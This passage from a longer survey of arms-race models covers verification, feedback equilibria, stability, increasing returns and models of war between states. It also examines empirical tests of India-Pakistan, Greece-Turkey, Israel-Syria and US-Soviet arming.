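| | Rival's weapons hidden | Rival's weapons visible |
|---|---|---|
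| Own weapons hidden | 40 | 23.3 |
| Own weapons visible | 33.5 | 22.5 |

Each state does better by opening its arsenal to inspection, whatever the other does. This is surprising because governments usually treat access to their weapons as a concession to be traded. The result holds only if the rival uses the information just to decide how much to build. In the missile war, an enemy that knew which silos were full could destroy more of them with each shot, so a state would have good reason to hide which ones were full.

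Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw conclude in the memorandum that countries should be encouraged to monitor each other's weapon stocks, because this would lead to some unilateral disarmament. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Competitive Model of Arms Accumulation*, a discussion-paper version of the same study, states that verification lowers stocks and raises welfare in both countries. The welfare claim remains in the published article.

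The benefit of observation depends mainly on w and grows as w rises. If w is zero, security rises linearly with the lead. This is the earlier case in which neither side reacts to the other, so both states hold 20 weapons whether or not they can see each other.

| w | Lead each side wants | Reaction, q | Stock without observation | Stock with observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 | 20 | 20 |
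| 0.005 | 60 | 0.017 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.02 | 15 | 0.05 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.105 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 20 | 10 |

A high w also means that a state becomes increasingly alarmed as it falls behind. Under Richardson's stability condition, strong reactions can make a race unstable, but in this model a state has a reason not to provoke a rival that would react strongly.

For observation to reduce stocks much, the rival must also be able to respond quickly. If c rises to 4, building fast becomes more expensive and q falls to 0.017. Observation then reduces stocks by only a tenth, from 5 weapons to 4.5.

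These examples assume that the first unit of building costs almost nothing. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw allow for a cost here but suggest setting it to zero to avoid solutions with negative stocks. If the first unit costs 1, the states settle at 10 weapons each if they cannot observe each other's weapons and 5 each if they can. Observation still reduces each arsenal by 5 weapons, but that is now a reduction of half instead of a quarter.

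### When observation makes a race worse

Other differential games give the opposite result. *Capacity Investment, Preemption and Commitment in an Infinite Horizon Model* (Reynolds 1987) models two firms that invest in production capacity. When one firm expands, the other's best response is to invest less, because the market has less room for it. Each firm therefore builds extra capacity to discourage its rival. If the firms commit to their investment in advance, this incentive disappears because neither can respond to the other's expansion. Capacity is therefore higher in the feedback equilibrium than in the open-loop one.

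Reynolds, in *Dynamic oligopoly with capacity adjustment costs*, finds the same incentive to pre-empt rivals even when firms can get rid of capacity they have built, but changing capacity is costly.

Figuières (2004), in *Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games*, explains why the results differ. The paper covers symmetric games with quadratic payoffs in which two players build up stocks. Whether the feedback outcome is closer to cooperation than the open-loop outcome depends on the coefficient of the product of the two stocks in the payoff. If the coefficient is positive, an increase in the rival's stock makes adding to one's own more valuable, so each player builds more when the other's stock rises. Figuières calls this *Markov complementarity* and proves that it brings the feedback outcome closer to cooperation. If the coefficient is negative, each player builds less when the other's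 stock rises, and the feedback outcome is further from cooperation. If it is zero, the two equilibria coincide.

Figuières illustrates the negative case with a duopoly like the one Reynolds studied. The firms would choose 10 units of capacity each as a cartel, but they settle at 12.5 in the open-loop equilibrium and about 13.1 in the feedback equilibrium. Among earlier studies, Figuières finds that feedback increases competition in several duopoly models but can reduce competition in models of arms races, advertising and public infrastructure.

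In the arms model, expanding −(w/2)(x − y)² gives a cross term of +wxy, so van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw could only have found that observation reduces arms. The cross term is positive for any index of defence that depends only on the lead and in which each weapon added to the lead brings less security than the one before. Assuming such an index is reasonable for two states of similar strength that mainly fear falling behind. It is less convincing when one side might give up, like the small state in the static model, for which another tank made no difference against an overwhelming arsenal.

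An arms race with a negative cross term is easy to construct. Keep the same costs of building, rate of wear and discount rate, but let the first state's security be

1.55x − 0.95y − 0.02x² − 0.0225xy − 0.00125y²,

with the roles reversed for the second state. A state still becomes safer when it adds weapons and less safe when its rival does, at least up to the stocks that the two sides reach. But the rival's weapons now reduce the value of its own. The feedback rule is

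u = 6 − 0.1x − 0.05y,

so each weapon on one side leads the other to build 0.05 fewer a year, where previously it led the other to build 0.05 more. Without observation the states settle at 20 weapons each, as before. With observation they settle at 24, because each builds extra weapons in the hope of discouraging the other. Both are worse off, and neither is discouraged enough to stop.

A treaty that lets each side monitor the other could therefore increase arms if the states think they can persuade their rivals to drop out of the arms race. Before recommending such a treaty based on these models, we would need to know whether a rival's build-up makes a government want more weapons or fewer.

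### How far apart are the two equilibria?

Cohen and Jian extend the case in which costs have no cross terms to games with random shocks, a fixed end date and any number of players, who may differ from one another. They prove that the open-loop and feedback equilibria of these games produce exactly the same behaviour, even if each player cares about the others' positions. In the arms model, this means that w does not have to be zero for observation to make no difference. If we replace −(w/2)(x − y)² with −(w/2)(x² + y²), both states settle at about 8.6 weapons whether or not they can observe each other's weapons.

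Cohen and Jian also bound the gap between the two equilibria when there are cross terms. If N is the number of players and ε measures how much the cross terms change the costs, the average squared gap is at most a constant times N³ε². The gap therefore shrinks to zero as N grows if ε falls fast enough. In their numerical example with 100 players, the two equilibria look almost identical, but each cross term is only 0.00001, compared with a weight of 2 on a player's own position.

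This bound is little help with a race between two rivals. It holds only when the number of players is large enough, and in the arms model the cross term is as large as the weight on a state's own weapons. The bound also limits only the size of the gap, so we still need the sign of the cross term to tell which equilibrium has more weapons.

### Other ways to respond

The comparison so far uses one feedback equilibrium, in which the rules are linear. *Uniqueness of Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in Infinite-Time Affine-Quadratic Differential-Games* (Lockwood 1996) gives conditions that guarantee a single feedback equilibrium in some two-player games with one shared quantity, and examples with several equilibria. Rowat (2007) studies non-linear rules in a linear-quadratic game about greenhouse gas emissions and traces the question to Tsutsui and Mino (1990).

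Reynolds shows that the capacity game has more credible equilibria when players can respond to past behavior by punishing a breach. In the arms example, two states could agree to build nothing and to return to the linear rule if either broke the agreement. This threat is credible because the linear rule is itself an equilibrium. A state that built for a year before its rival noticed would lose about 20 overall, so it would do better to comply. Observation could then cut each side's loss from 40 to zero, compared with 22.5 under the linear equilibrium.

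Even without memory, states may be able to do better than the linear rule, as in Yamaguchi's disarmament game. In *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, Jaakkola and Wagener (2026) find all the symmetric feedback equilibria, except any with infinitely many jumps, of a climate game that van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw introduced in 1992. Each country benefits from its own emissions, and all suffer from the shared stock of carbon. In the linear equilibrium, each country emits more because it expects the others to cut back as carbon builds up, much as each firm in the capacity game expects its rival to give way.

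In other equilibria, countries change their emissions abruptly when carbon reaches certain levels. In one example with five major powers, the countries emit heavily until the stock reaches 0.6 trillion tonnes, then cut emissions sharply to hold the stock there. If it rises above that level, they all emit more, and the stock drifts up towards 3.7 trillion tonnes. This prospect deters each country from emitting a little extra. The threat depends only on the current stock, so the countries don't have to remember who caused the rise.

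Jaakkola and Wagener prove that the linear equilibrium is the worst of those in which welfare changes without sudden jumps as the stock changes. In their calibration, it achieves slightly more than half of the gain that full cooperation would bring over ignoring climate damage, while the best equilibria achieve between 80 and 100 per cent of it. Other equilibria have sudden drops in welfare, and at high levels of carbon these can be worse than the linear one. In these cases every country emits heavily because the others do, and no country can bring the stock down alone.

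The linear equilibrium may not also be the worst one in an arms race, because each state dislikes only its rival's stock, whereas all the countries in the climate game dislike the same stock. Still, equal states would build less if each responded more strongly to the other's lead. Under any smooth rule that depends on the lead, equal states build s divided by c(r + δ + the rival's response to one weapon of lead). If that response could be 0.15 instead of 0.05, with w still at 0.02, stocks would fall from 15 to 10. However, it is hard to find a rule this strong that both sides would want to follow from every pair of stocks.

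A ceiling on arsenals, like the carbon limit, would be harder to model. When two states are equally armed, the lead is zero however many weapons they hold, so a rule that stopped them at ten each would have to depend on both stocks. Jaakkola and Wagener's method covers games with a single stock, and they leave games with several stocks to future work.

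## Can a race between optimizing states still run away?

In Richardson's equations, a race runs away when the two sides' reactions to each other outweigh their fatigue. That cannot happen in the feedback equilibrium that van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw derived, because a state's fatigue coefficient there always equals its defence coefficient plus depreciation. The first state's stock follows

dx/dt = g + k(y − x) − δx,

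and the second's follows the same equation with x and y swapped. In Richardson's notation, l = k and a = b = k + δ, so

**ab − kl = (k + δ)² − k² = δ(2k + δ).**

This is positive whenever weapons wear out, so Richardson's stability condition holds however strongly the states react. It also holds when the states are not identical. If their defence coefficients are k and l and their fatigue coefficients are a = k + δ and b = l + δ, then ab − kl = δ(k + l + δ), which is also positive.

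Adding and subtracting the two equations shows why:

d(x + y)/dt = 2g − δ(x + y)

d(x − y)/dt = −(2k + δ)(x − y)

The reactions don't change the total, because the state that is behind adds as much as the state that is ahead holds back. They only help close the gap. With k = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, as in the earlier example, if a scare leaves each side with ten extra weapons, that excess halves in about seven years, while a lead of ten weapons halves in three and a half.

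This stability comes from assuming that only the lead matters, so neither state wants to answer one weapon with more than one. If the states aim for a ratio instead, the race can run away, as it could in the static model. Suppose each state in the one-year game with w = 0.5 wants p weapons for each one its rival holds. If they play that game every year, the total settles when p is below 1.2 and grows without limit when p is above 1.2.

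### Waste without runaway

The symmetric game fails in a different way, by settling at a level of arms that benefits neither side. In the example with observation, both sides keep 15 weapons permanently, with neither ahead. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw point out that this waste disappears if neither side wants a lead. Both would still react to any imbalance, but their arsenals would run down to zero, as they would under cooperation. The waste therefore comes from the wish to be ahead rather than from the reactions that Richardson's coefficients measure. Zou (2025), in *Mean Field Games and Global Arms Races*, also finds excessive arming in a model with three major powers and many minor countries.

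A finite but wasteful equilibrium resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, but an arms race can also fit other simple games. In *Deadlock*, both states prefer mutual arming to mutual restraint, so neither sees the arms as wasted. In *Chicken*, each wants to arm if the other will not, but would rather back down than have both arm. In a *Stag Hunt*, each prefers restraint if it can count on the other's, and arms only if it cannot.

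Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, worked out which games the utility functions behind Richardson-type models can produce. Lichbach examined a general form and two specific ones. Neither specific form can produce the outcome of a Stag Hunt. One of them is also inconsistent with the outcomes of Chicken, but fits those of a Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock.

The same test applies to the lead model. Suppose each state can hold either ten weapons or none, with s = 0.3 and w = 0.02 as before. A lead of ten then adds 2 to a state's yearly payoff, and being ten behind subtracts 4. The table shows the first state's yearly payoff for two burdens of keeping ten weapons.

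| | Burden of 0.5 | Burden of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state arms | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first state arms | 1.5 | −1 |
| Only the second state arms | −4 | −4 |
| Both arm | −0.5 | −3 |

With the lower burden, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the first state does better by arming no matter what the second does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had armed. With the higher burden, the first state does better by arming only if its rival is armed, so the game is a Stag Hunt. The game can't be Deadlock, because two equal arsenals cost something and add no security, or Chicken, because arming is always worth 2 more against an armed rival than against an unarmed one.

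Since this utility function also leads to Richardson's equations, Lichbach's exclusion of the Stag Hunt seems to depend on the two forms chosen. A general exclusion would be awkward, because the political scientist Robert Jervis used this game in 1978 to model the security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to become safer make the other less safe (O'Neill 1990, *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*). O'Neill adds that governments apparently do end up at the worse of the game's two equilibria, each fearing that the other will arm.

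A treaty needs enforcement for as long as it lasts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but reassurance is enough in the Stag Hunt, because neither side wants to cheat once it trusts the other. The high burden produces a Stag Hunt here only because weapons come in a block of ten. If states can add weapons one at a time and the first costs almost nothing, as in the continuous game, a state always gains by adding a few, and the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma.

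### Increasing returns

All the models so far assume that the burden of arms rises at least in proportion to their number. Software is different, because the first copy is expensive to write and each further copy costs almost nothing. Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, argued that computers, electronics and information had made modern weapons more like software. With increasing returns, a race can have several stable equilibria, and both sides may be better off at a lower one.

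The static model with c = w = 1, p = 1 and m = 10 shows how this can happen. It had a single resting point of 10 weapons each, where each state's loss was 100. Suppose a state can also run an automated production line, which adds a fixed 150 to the state's loss but cuts the weight on the burden of arms from 1 to 0.25. A state with the line buys 80 per cent of the weapons it wants instead of half. The line is worth having only if the state wants more than about 32 weapons, which is the case once its rival holds about 22.

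| | Without production lines | With production lines |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's resting stock | 10 | 40 |
| Each side's loss | 100 | 400 |

Both 10 weapons each and 40 weapons each are equilibria. A state needs a production line if its rival holds 40 weapons, but not if its rival holds 10. If both states start with 20, they drift down to 10, and if both start with 25, they climb to 40.

Arms control is therefore easier than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a treaty only has to get both sides past the tipping point. Once it has cut them from 40 weapons to 20, each side does best to close its production line and keep cutting to 10 without further enforcement. After a smaller cut, to 25, both sides would build back up to 40 as soon as the treaty expired. The example treats the production line as a yearly expense. If most of its cost were paid once, at the start, the line would still be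 there after the cuts, and the treaty would have to dismantle it too.

Increasing returns can also bring back runaway races. If each state wants 1.5 weapons for each one its rival holds, and the production line adds 300 to the loss instead of 150, the old resting point of 20 survives because neither state wants a line at that level. But once both hold more than about 23, they open their lines, and each adds 1.2 weapons for every extra one its rival holds. There is no resting point above that level. The states have the same goals as before and choose the best stock at every step, but three or four extra weapons on each side are enough to turn a stable race into one that stops only when the money runs out.

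Brito and Intriligator also concluded that, because weapons cost less per unit in large production runs, rivals might specialize and sell weapons to each other, and a third country might supply both. They thought that Richardson's model, which assumes constant or diminishing returns, could not account for some features of modern arms races and should give way to a new paradigm. That may be too strong, since their own earlier diagram of two reaction curves already allowed several crossings, and Richardson's equations still describe small movements well near any stable crossing. The 1999 argument gives a reason to expect several crossings, in which case coefficients estimated near one equilibrium are an unreliable guide to what happens far away from it.

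### When the solution blows up

Zou (2025) finds a more severe instability in *Strategic Arms Accumulation as a Stochastic Differential Game*, which models two rivals that each value their own military stock and dislike the other's. Their perception of the threat or their aggressiveness may suddenly jump. Zou solves the linear-quadratic case with Riccati equations and finds thresholds beyond which deterrence collapses and the feedback solution "blows up" in finite time.

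Riccati equations are solved backwards from the end of the game, and a coefficient in a state's future payoff can become infinite along the way. This doesn't mean that the state's arsenal will become infinite on some date. If the coefficient becomes infinite 40 years from the end, the method gives no feedback rule for a game that lasts longer than that.

A single state is enough to show the difference. Suppose that x weapons give it (h/2)x² of security a year, so each weapon adds more than the one before. Building costs u²/2, the discount rate is 0.05 and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. With τ years left, the value of the stock is (P/2)x², where

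dP/dτ = h − 0.25P + P²,

and the state's best rule is to build u = Px. P starts at zero when no time is left. What happens as the horizon lengthens depends on h.

| h | P over a long horizon | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Settles at 0.05 | Stock shrinks by 5 per cent a year |
| 0.0154 | Settles at 0.11 | Stock grows by 1 per cent a year |
| 0.02 | Infinite at about 40 years | None beyond 40 years |

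The middle row is a true runaway, because the state has a best plan and its arsenal grows forever under it. In the last row, no plan is best if the horizon is longer than 40 years, because the state can improve on any build-up by starting with a larger one, and its possible payoff has no upper limit. A small jump in h, of the kind Zou calls a regime shock, can move the state from one row to the other.

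Zou's result is therefore best read as a failure of the linear feedback equilibrium to exist, not as a prediction of what states would do. The threshold may still mark a real change in behaviour. If the case in the last row included a budget, a best plan would exist again, but it would probably involve building as fast as the economy allows. To find out what happens beyond such a threshold, we would have to solve the model with a spending limit.

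*On Stability of Nonlinear Armsbuilding Security Games* proves that a game among several nations has a unique equilibrium with positive arms, even without an explicit budget or any other cap on what they can choose. The proof relies on each nation's utility falling without limit as arms become very large, which makes an enormous arsenal unattractive whatever the others do. The example above violates that condition whenever the security from more weapons grows faster than their cost.

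### Arms that grow with the economy

A budget ceiling stops a race only if the ceiling stays still. Consider again the state in Brito's model whose utility is ln C + 0.5(ln x − ln y), which held 250 weapons on an income of 100. If its income grows by 3 per cent a year, its best plan keeps arms in a fixed proportion to income:

x = 0.5N/(r + 1.5(δ + 0.03)).

When income is 100, the state now holds 204 weapons, fewer than before, because it will be richer later and can put off part of the expense. Fifty years later, its income is 448 and it holds 915 weapons. The stock has no upper limit, yet the state never spends more than 26.5 per cent of its income on building weapons.

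Two such states meet the definition of runaway, since both stocks grow without limit. But neither state reacts to its rival, so fear cannot be driving the growth. A more useful test in a growing economy is whether arms keep rising as a share of income. In Richardson's runaway they do, until the money runs out, but the growth in this example could continue forever.

Cheaper weapons also raise the ceiling on how many a state can afford. If incomes grow by 3 per cent a year and the cost of keeping a weapon falls by 5 per cent, that ceiling rises by about 8 per cent a year. States with ambitious ratio goals would then arm at that rate, even if they had foreseen little or none of their future growth.

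### When the race is too expensive to run

Once states can attack, they have another way out of a costly race. In the simple version of Fearon's model, described earlier, an attacker with a large enough advantage was certain to win. In a fuller version, the odds of winning depend on the ratio of forces. Equal states still build to the lowest level at which suddenly adding a unit would not make an attack worthwhile. That level is higher if conquest is more valuable, war costs less, attackers have a greater advantage or a secret build-up is harder to detect. Better observation therefore again means fewer weapons, this time because it shortens the head start a state could gain by building in secret.

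The states may decide that reaching this level is not worth the expense. In Fearon's numerical example, each state has an income of 1 per period and values the next period at 90 per cent of the present one. A unit of arms costs 0.5, and a conqueror gains 80 per cent of the loser's resources. With these numbers, Fearon's formulas give the following average payoffs for two states that start with no arms.

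| | Odds of winning equal the ratio of arms | Odds equal the square of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First stable level | 3 units each | 6 units each |
| Payoff from building up to it | 0.865 | 0.766 |
| Payoff from building once and fighting | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Outcome | Build-up, then peace | War at the outset |

When arms are more decisive, a peaceful build-up takes twice as long and costs too much, so the states prefer to fight at even odds. Two states that already had four or five units each would build up to six rather than fight, because they have already paid for most of the build-up. The danger comes from expecting an expensive race, so anyone who looked only at how fast the two sides were arming would miss it. Peace is also fragile when it survives by a margin of only 0.005.

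Work with a similar structure supports the claim that military technology matters. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) proves that moving from an extreme advantage for defenders to an extreme advantage for attackers changes the game's only outcome from peace to war. While peace lasts, each shift in the attackers' favor makes states worse off.

Differences between the states create another path to war. Suppose that one state is greedy and the other wants only security. If the security-seeking state were sure to arm, the greedy one would save its money. But then the security-seeking state would have no reason to arm, and the greedy one could build and attack. No pair of definite choices is stable, so in equilibrium each side arms with some probability. Fearon interprets these probabilities as each government's uncertainty about what the other will decide, rather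 than as leaders choosing at random.

War is unlikely in Fearon's examples of this case, but the risk rises if the race continues. In one example, the total chance of war is about 1.5 per cent. The race has only about a 2 per cent chance of reaching a second round, but if it does, the chance of war is 46 per cent. Making the greedy state less greedy can increase the chance of war. When Fearon lowered the value of conquest from 80 to 70 per cent of the loser's resources, the total chance of war rose from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, because the safe state became more willing to risk not arming.

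In this model, arms control can do little to prevent a build-up. A state that is cheated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can punish the cheat by arming later, but here it may already have been conquered, so no level of arms below the first stable one can last. Arms control can help only with reductions. If war becomes less attractive and the stable level falls from four units to three, a state that cut alone would invite attack. Both could safely cut together, and would want to if weapons cost something to keep. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* likewise finds that lasting peace without arms is rare when states can invest in the means to eliminate a rival, even though diplomacy in its model always achieves the best available equilibrium.

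### Hawks, doves and deterrents

In Fearon's model, weapons last forever and cost nothing to maintain. In Jackson and Morelli's *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2007), by contrast, two countries choose their arms afresh in every period, see each other's choice and then decide whether to fight. Arms don't accumulate, so a race in the ordinary sense is impossible, but war is much harder to avoid.

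The result depends on the cost of war. In one example, the next period counts half as much as the present one, the winner gains half of the loser's future income, and the loser keeps nothing.

| Cost of war, as a share of one period's income | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Half or more | Neither country arms, and peace lasts |
| Between an eighth and a half | War breaks out at a random time |
| An eighth or less | Both arm and fight at once |

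When war is cheap, evenly matched countries fight to escape the future cost of arming, much as Fearon's states do. The middle case has no counterpart among Fearon's equal states. If both countries armed heavily and neither meant to attack, each could save money by arming slightly less. But if arms fell far enough, one side would gain by arming heavily and attacking. Countries therefore vary their choice from period to period among three kinds of arsenal. *Doves* are sometimes attacked and never attack, *hawks* sometimes attack and are never attacked, and *deterrents* are too strong for some hawks to attack but are not the best choice against a weak rival. Jackson and Morelli prove that deterrents must be present. Without them, heavy arms would be better than light ones against every rival, and no country would choose to be a dove.

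Equal states can keep the peace in Fearon's model because a state that has reached the stable level has already paid for its weapons and saves nothing by disarming. The depreciation rate, δ, is zero in Fearon's model and 100 per cent in Jackson and Morelli's, with real arsenals somewhere in between. Fearon also considers weapons that must be maintained. If upkeep is expensive enough, no stable level exists, because victory would also free the winner from paying for deterrence.

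The two models also differ on the effects of military technology. In Fearon's symmetric case, an advantage for attackers makes war at the outset more likely. In a version of Jackson and Morelli's model with three levels of arms, a higher chance that hawks defeat doves makes peace more likely, because countries move from both extremes towards deterrents. If countries can negotiate binding settlements more often, war becomes less frequent overall, but more countries choose to be hawks, and war becomes more likely whenever no settlement is possible. Average welfare stays the same, because countries use what they save by fighting less to strengthen their bargaining positions.

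## Can data distinguish deliberate arming from automatic reaction?

Optimizing models often lead to equations of the same form as Richardson's, so both kinds of model may fit the same record of two growing arsenals. Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same data. For example, in Richardson's stable race, both sides started with nothing and approached 50 units. The four explanations below all give stocks of 32, 43 and 48 units after 10, 20 and 30 years.

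| Explanation | Defence, k | Fatigue, a | Grievance, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state reacts to the other by reflex | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Each state plans ahead and wants a lead | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Each ministry closes a tenth of the gap to a fixed target of 50 units a year | 0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Each arms industry makes 5 units a year, and a tenth of the stock wears out | 0 | 0.1 | 5 |

When the two stocks are always equal, ky − ax equals −(a − k)x, so only the difference between a and k affects the series. That difference is 0.1 in every row. The fatigue coefficient also has a different meaning in each row, which is the ambiguity Smith pointed out.

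The explanations predict different behavior when the two arsenals diverge. Suppose an ally gives one state ten extra units. The rival then arms faster by one unit a year in the first row, by half a unit in the second, and no faster in the last two. This distinguishes reaction from domestic causes, but not reflex from choice, because a reflex with k = 0.05 would produce exactly the same increase as the plan.

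Researchers can distinguish deliberate arming from automatic reaction only when costs, goals or information change. In the one-year game, doubling the cost of building lowers both the grievance term and the defence coefficient. That alone is weak evidence of choice, since a public might also tire sooner of expensive weapons. A change in the rival's costs is a better test. When an ally paid half of one state's costs in that game, the other state's defence coefficient fell even though nothing had changed at home, whereas an automatic reaction would have left the coefficient unchanged.

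A change in information may be harder to detect. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, observation lowered the constant in the building rule by a quarter but barely changed the apparent response to a gap. A researcher who looked for the effect of inspections in the defence coefficient would probably miss it.

### Why a close fit proves little

Smith notes that military budgets change slowly, so last year's spending predicts this year's well whatever drives the budgets. Short series make the fit look even better. Rattinger calculates that with six yearly observations and four explanatory variables, a model must explain more than 99 per cent of the variation before its fit is statistically significant.

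Persistent surprises also distort the coefficients. Suppose a state carries half of its arms level forward each year, and half of any budget surprise also carries over to the next year. By Rattinger's formula, a researcher who ignores the second effect and includes no other variables would estimate the share of arms carried forward at 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the fatigue coefficient at 0.2 instead of 0.5. The error is much smaller when the equation includes outside influences.

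Expectations create another ambiguity. Rattinger derives an equation for a state that responds to the rival stock it expects and revises that expectation gradually. This year's arms then depend on the state's own arms in the previous two years and on the rival's arms last year. Suppose the three coefficients are 1.3, −0.4 and 0.1. Two quite different states fit them:

| | Slow to change its arms | Slow to change its mind |
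|---|---|---|
| Share of last year's arms carried forward | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weight on its old forecast | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Response to each rival weapon it expects | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Only the pattern of random errors could tell them apart, which is a lot to ask of 20 or 30 observations.

Researchers also have to choose whether to measure arms by budgets, shares of national product or counts of weapons, and which exchange rates and time lags to use. If the estimates contradict Richardson's model, any of these choices may be at fault. Smith also warns that a researcher with so much freedom can keep searching until some version confirms what they already believed.

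### From 1908 to the nuclear tests

Richardson took the nearly exponential growth of military spending in 1908–14 as support for his model, but he measured only the slope k − a, which cannot separate reaction from domestic growth. Both alliances may also have been responding to a third party. Rattinger reports a proof, in his 1975 book, that the pre-war data disconfirm Richardson's two-nation model.

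Later work has found few stable reactions. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude that theory gives little reason to expect constant coefficients and that most of the evidence is consistent with this. Smith's 2020 review also finds limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. We would expect coefficients to shift if states choose their arms, but also if there were no real relationship to estimate. The shifts support deliberate choice only if a theory can predict their timing and direction, for example by calculating the coefficients from costs, as Simaan and Cruz proposed.

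India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception. Their military spending in constant dollars fitted a stable action-reaction process for 1962–97, but Smith reports that it seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries went nuclear. Deliberate choice could explain the break, because once a state has a nuclear deterrent, another tank adds less to its security and it has less reason to match its rival's conventional spending. However, this explanation came after the event, and a single break could have many causes.

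Sheikh and Aslam (2015), in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?*, studied 1972–2010 and concluded that there is a race. They used the *generalized method of moments* (GMM) because each country's spending may affect the other's within the same year, which biases an ordinary regression. GMM uses past spending to isolate the part of each change not caused by that year's surprises. The table shows how much one country's spending rises for each extra dollar the other spends.

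| Measure of the rival's spending | Method | Pakistan's response | India's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the same year | GMM | 0.45 | 2.21 |
| Change in the same year | Ordinary regression | −0.17 | −0.94 |
| Level in the previous year | Ordinary regression | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The responses in the last row are not statistically significant, so the conclusion rests on the first row. Both numbers there come from a single relationship among the same four quantities. Rearranging the equation for Pakistan to put India's change on the left gives the equation for India, with every coefficient the same. The response of 2.21 is one divided by 0.4524, the unrounded figure for Pakistan. The relationship could be Pakistan's reaction, India's reaction or a mixture of both.

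This also explains a result that puzzled Sheikh and Aslam. Pakistan's grievance term was positive, which suggests hostility, while India's was negative, which suggests friendship. India's term is just Pakistan's after the rearrangement reversed its sign.

Sheikh and Aslam's spending figures fit the reported breakdown better than their conclusion does. Between the 1990s and the following decade, India's average real spending rose by 52 per cent and Pakistan's fell by 13 per cent. Their review of earlier work also shows that findings vary with the period and the variables. A study of 1960–85 found that Pakistan responded to India but India did not respond to Pakistan. Another, covering 1947–90, found that each country spent less when its rival spent more, but spent more when its rival behaved aggressively. The second result suggests that governments were judging intentions as well as counting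 weapons.

Deliberate arming has been just as hard to distinguish from automatic reaction in the case of Greece and Turkey. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) found some long-run link between the two countries' military spending, but not of Richardson's type. *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Sola, Spagnolo and Smith, 2000) replaced the reaction equations with a repeated game in which each country chooses a high or low share of military spending. Bar-El and colleagues cite the results as evidence of a Prisoner's Dilemma. This kind of game models choices directly, but the spending data would look the same whether a government copied its rival out of habit or as a strategy.

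### Calculating the plans of Israel and Syria

For the model of Israel and Syria described earlier, Bar-El and colleagues used budgets, growth rates and weapon prices to calculate what two planners would do, rather than estimating reactions from past spending. They solved the game for eight five-year periods but reported only the first five, so that the end of the game would not distort the results.

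In the model, Syria can buy conventional weapons and cheaper weapons of mass destruction. Israel can buy conventional weapons and expensive modern systems that counter Syria's weapons of mass destruction. A country that plans for the whole horizon commits to its plan at the start. The table gives Israel's total discounted utility first and Syria's second.

| | Syria plans one period at a time | Syria plans the whole horizon |
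|---|---|---|
| Israel plans one period at a time | 37.5, 10.3 | 28.7, 11.2 |
| Israel plans the whole horizon | 43.1, 6.9 | 31.1, 7.9 |

This Prisoner's Dilemma persists for a wide range of parameter values around the original ones.

The calculation assumes that each government acts as a single planner who maximizes national welfare and takes the other's decisions into account. It also assumes that Syria intends to use its weapons of mass destruction in future wars, and it represents each government's attitude to security with parameters in its welfare function. Bar-El and colleagues did not compare the calculated arsenals with what the two countries bought, so they showed that planning ahead would be beneficial but not that either government did it.

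Some of their other evidence, however, looks more like bureaucratic inertia than foresight. They report that Israel responded very late to the decline of Syria's conventional forces and continued to spend heavily against a shrinking threat. A stronger test would calculate purchases under both kinds of planning and check which came closer to actual purchases.

### Were the fears exaggerated?

In two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter found that US forecasts had underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s. His finding challenged a common account of the Cold War, in which the United States kept overestimating Soviet forces and built weapons to match threats that did not exist.

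The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* supports the finding. It states that forecasts in the 1960s underestimated Soviet deployments of intercontinental missile launchers by about as many launchers as earlier forecasts had overestimated them, although the error was a much smaller share of the force. The forecasters had failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed US missile deployments.

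US intelligence agencies had also overestimated Soviet forces earlier. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, describes a December 1957 estimate that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four. Yet at the end of the 1950s the same agencies expected about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually deployed 709. Garthoff attributes this underestimate partly to analysts who assumed that Soviet planners shared US priorities, when the Soviet Union had good reason to worry about forces closer to home.

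Exaggerated fear may therefore help explain US arming around 1960, but it cannot explain the race in general. Wohlstetter's finding still does not rule out that the United States was reacting. A forecast can be too low and still predict rapid growth, and governments keep receiving weapons they ordered years earlier in response to an old forecast.

Missile numbers are also only part of a threat. In letters published as the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Paul S. Warnke accused Wohlstetter of choosing his measures selectively. He wrote that US officials in the same period regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet progress with multiple warheads. Gregory Jones, who had worked on Wohlstetter's articles, defended them as an attempt to base policy on facts.

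Warnke's objection matters in the missile-war model, where a country needs fy + R missiles to deter an attack. Suppose R is 200 and the rival will have 1,000 missiles (y), each of which will destroy an average of 0.3 of the country's missiles (f). The country then needs 500. If it expects the rival to have only 800 missiles but thinks each will destroy 0.5, it will build 600, so it exaggerates the threat even though it underestimates the rival's arsenal.

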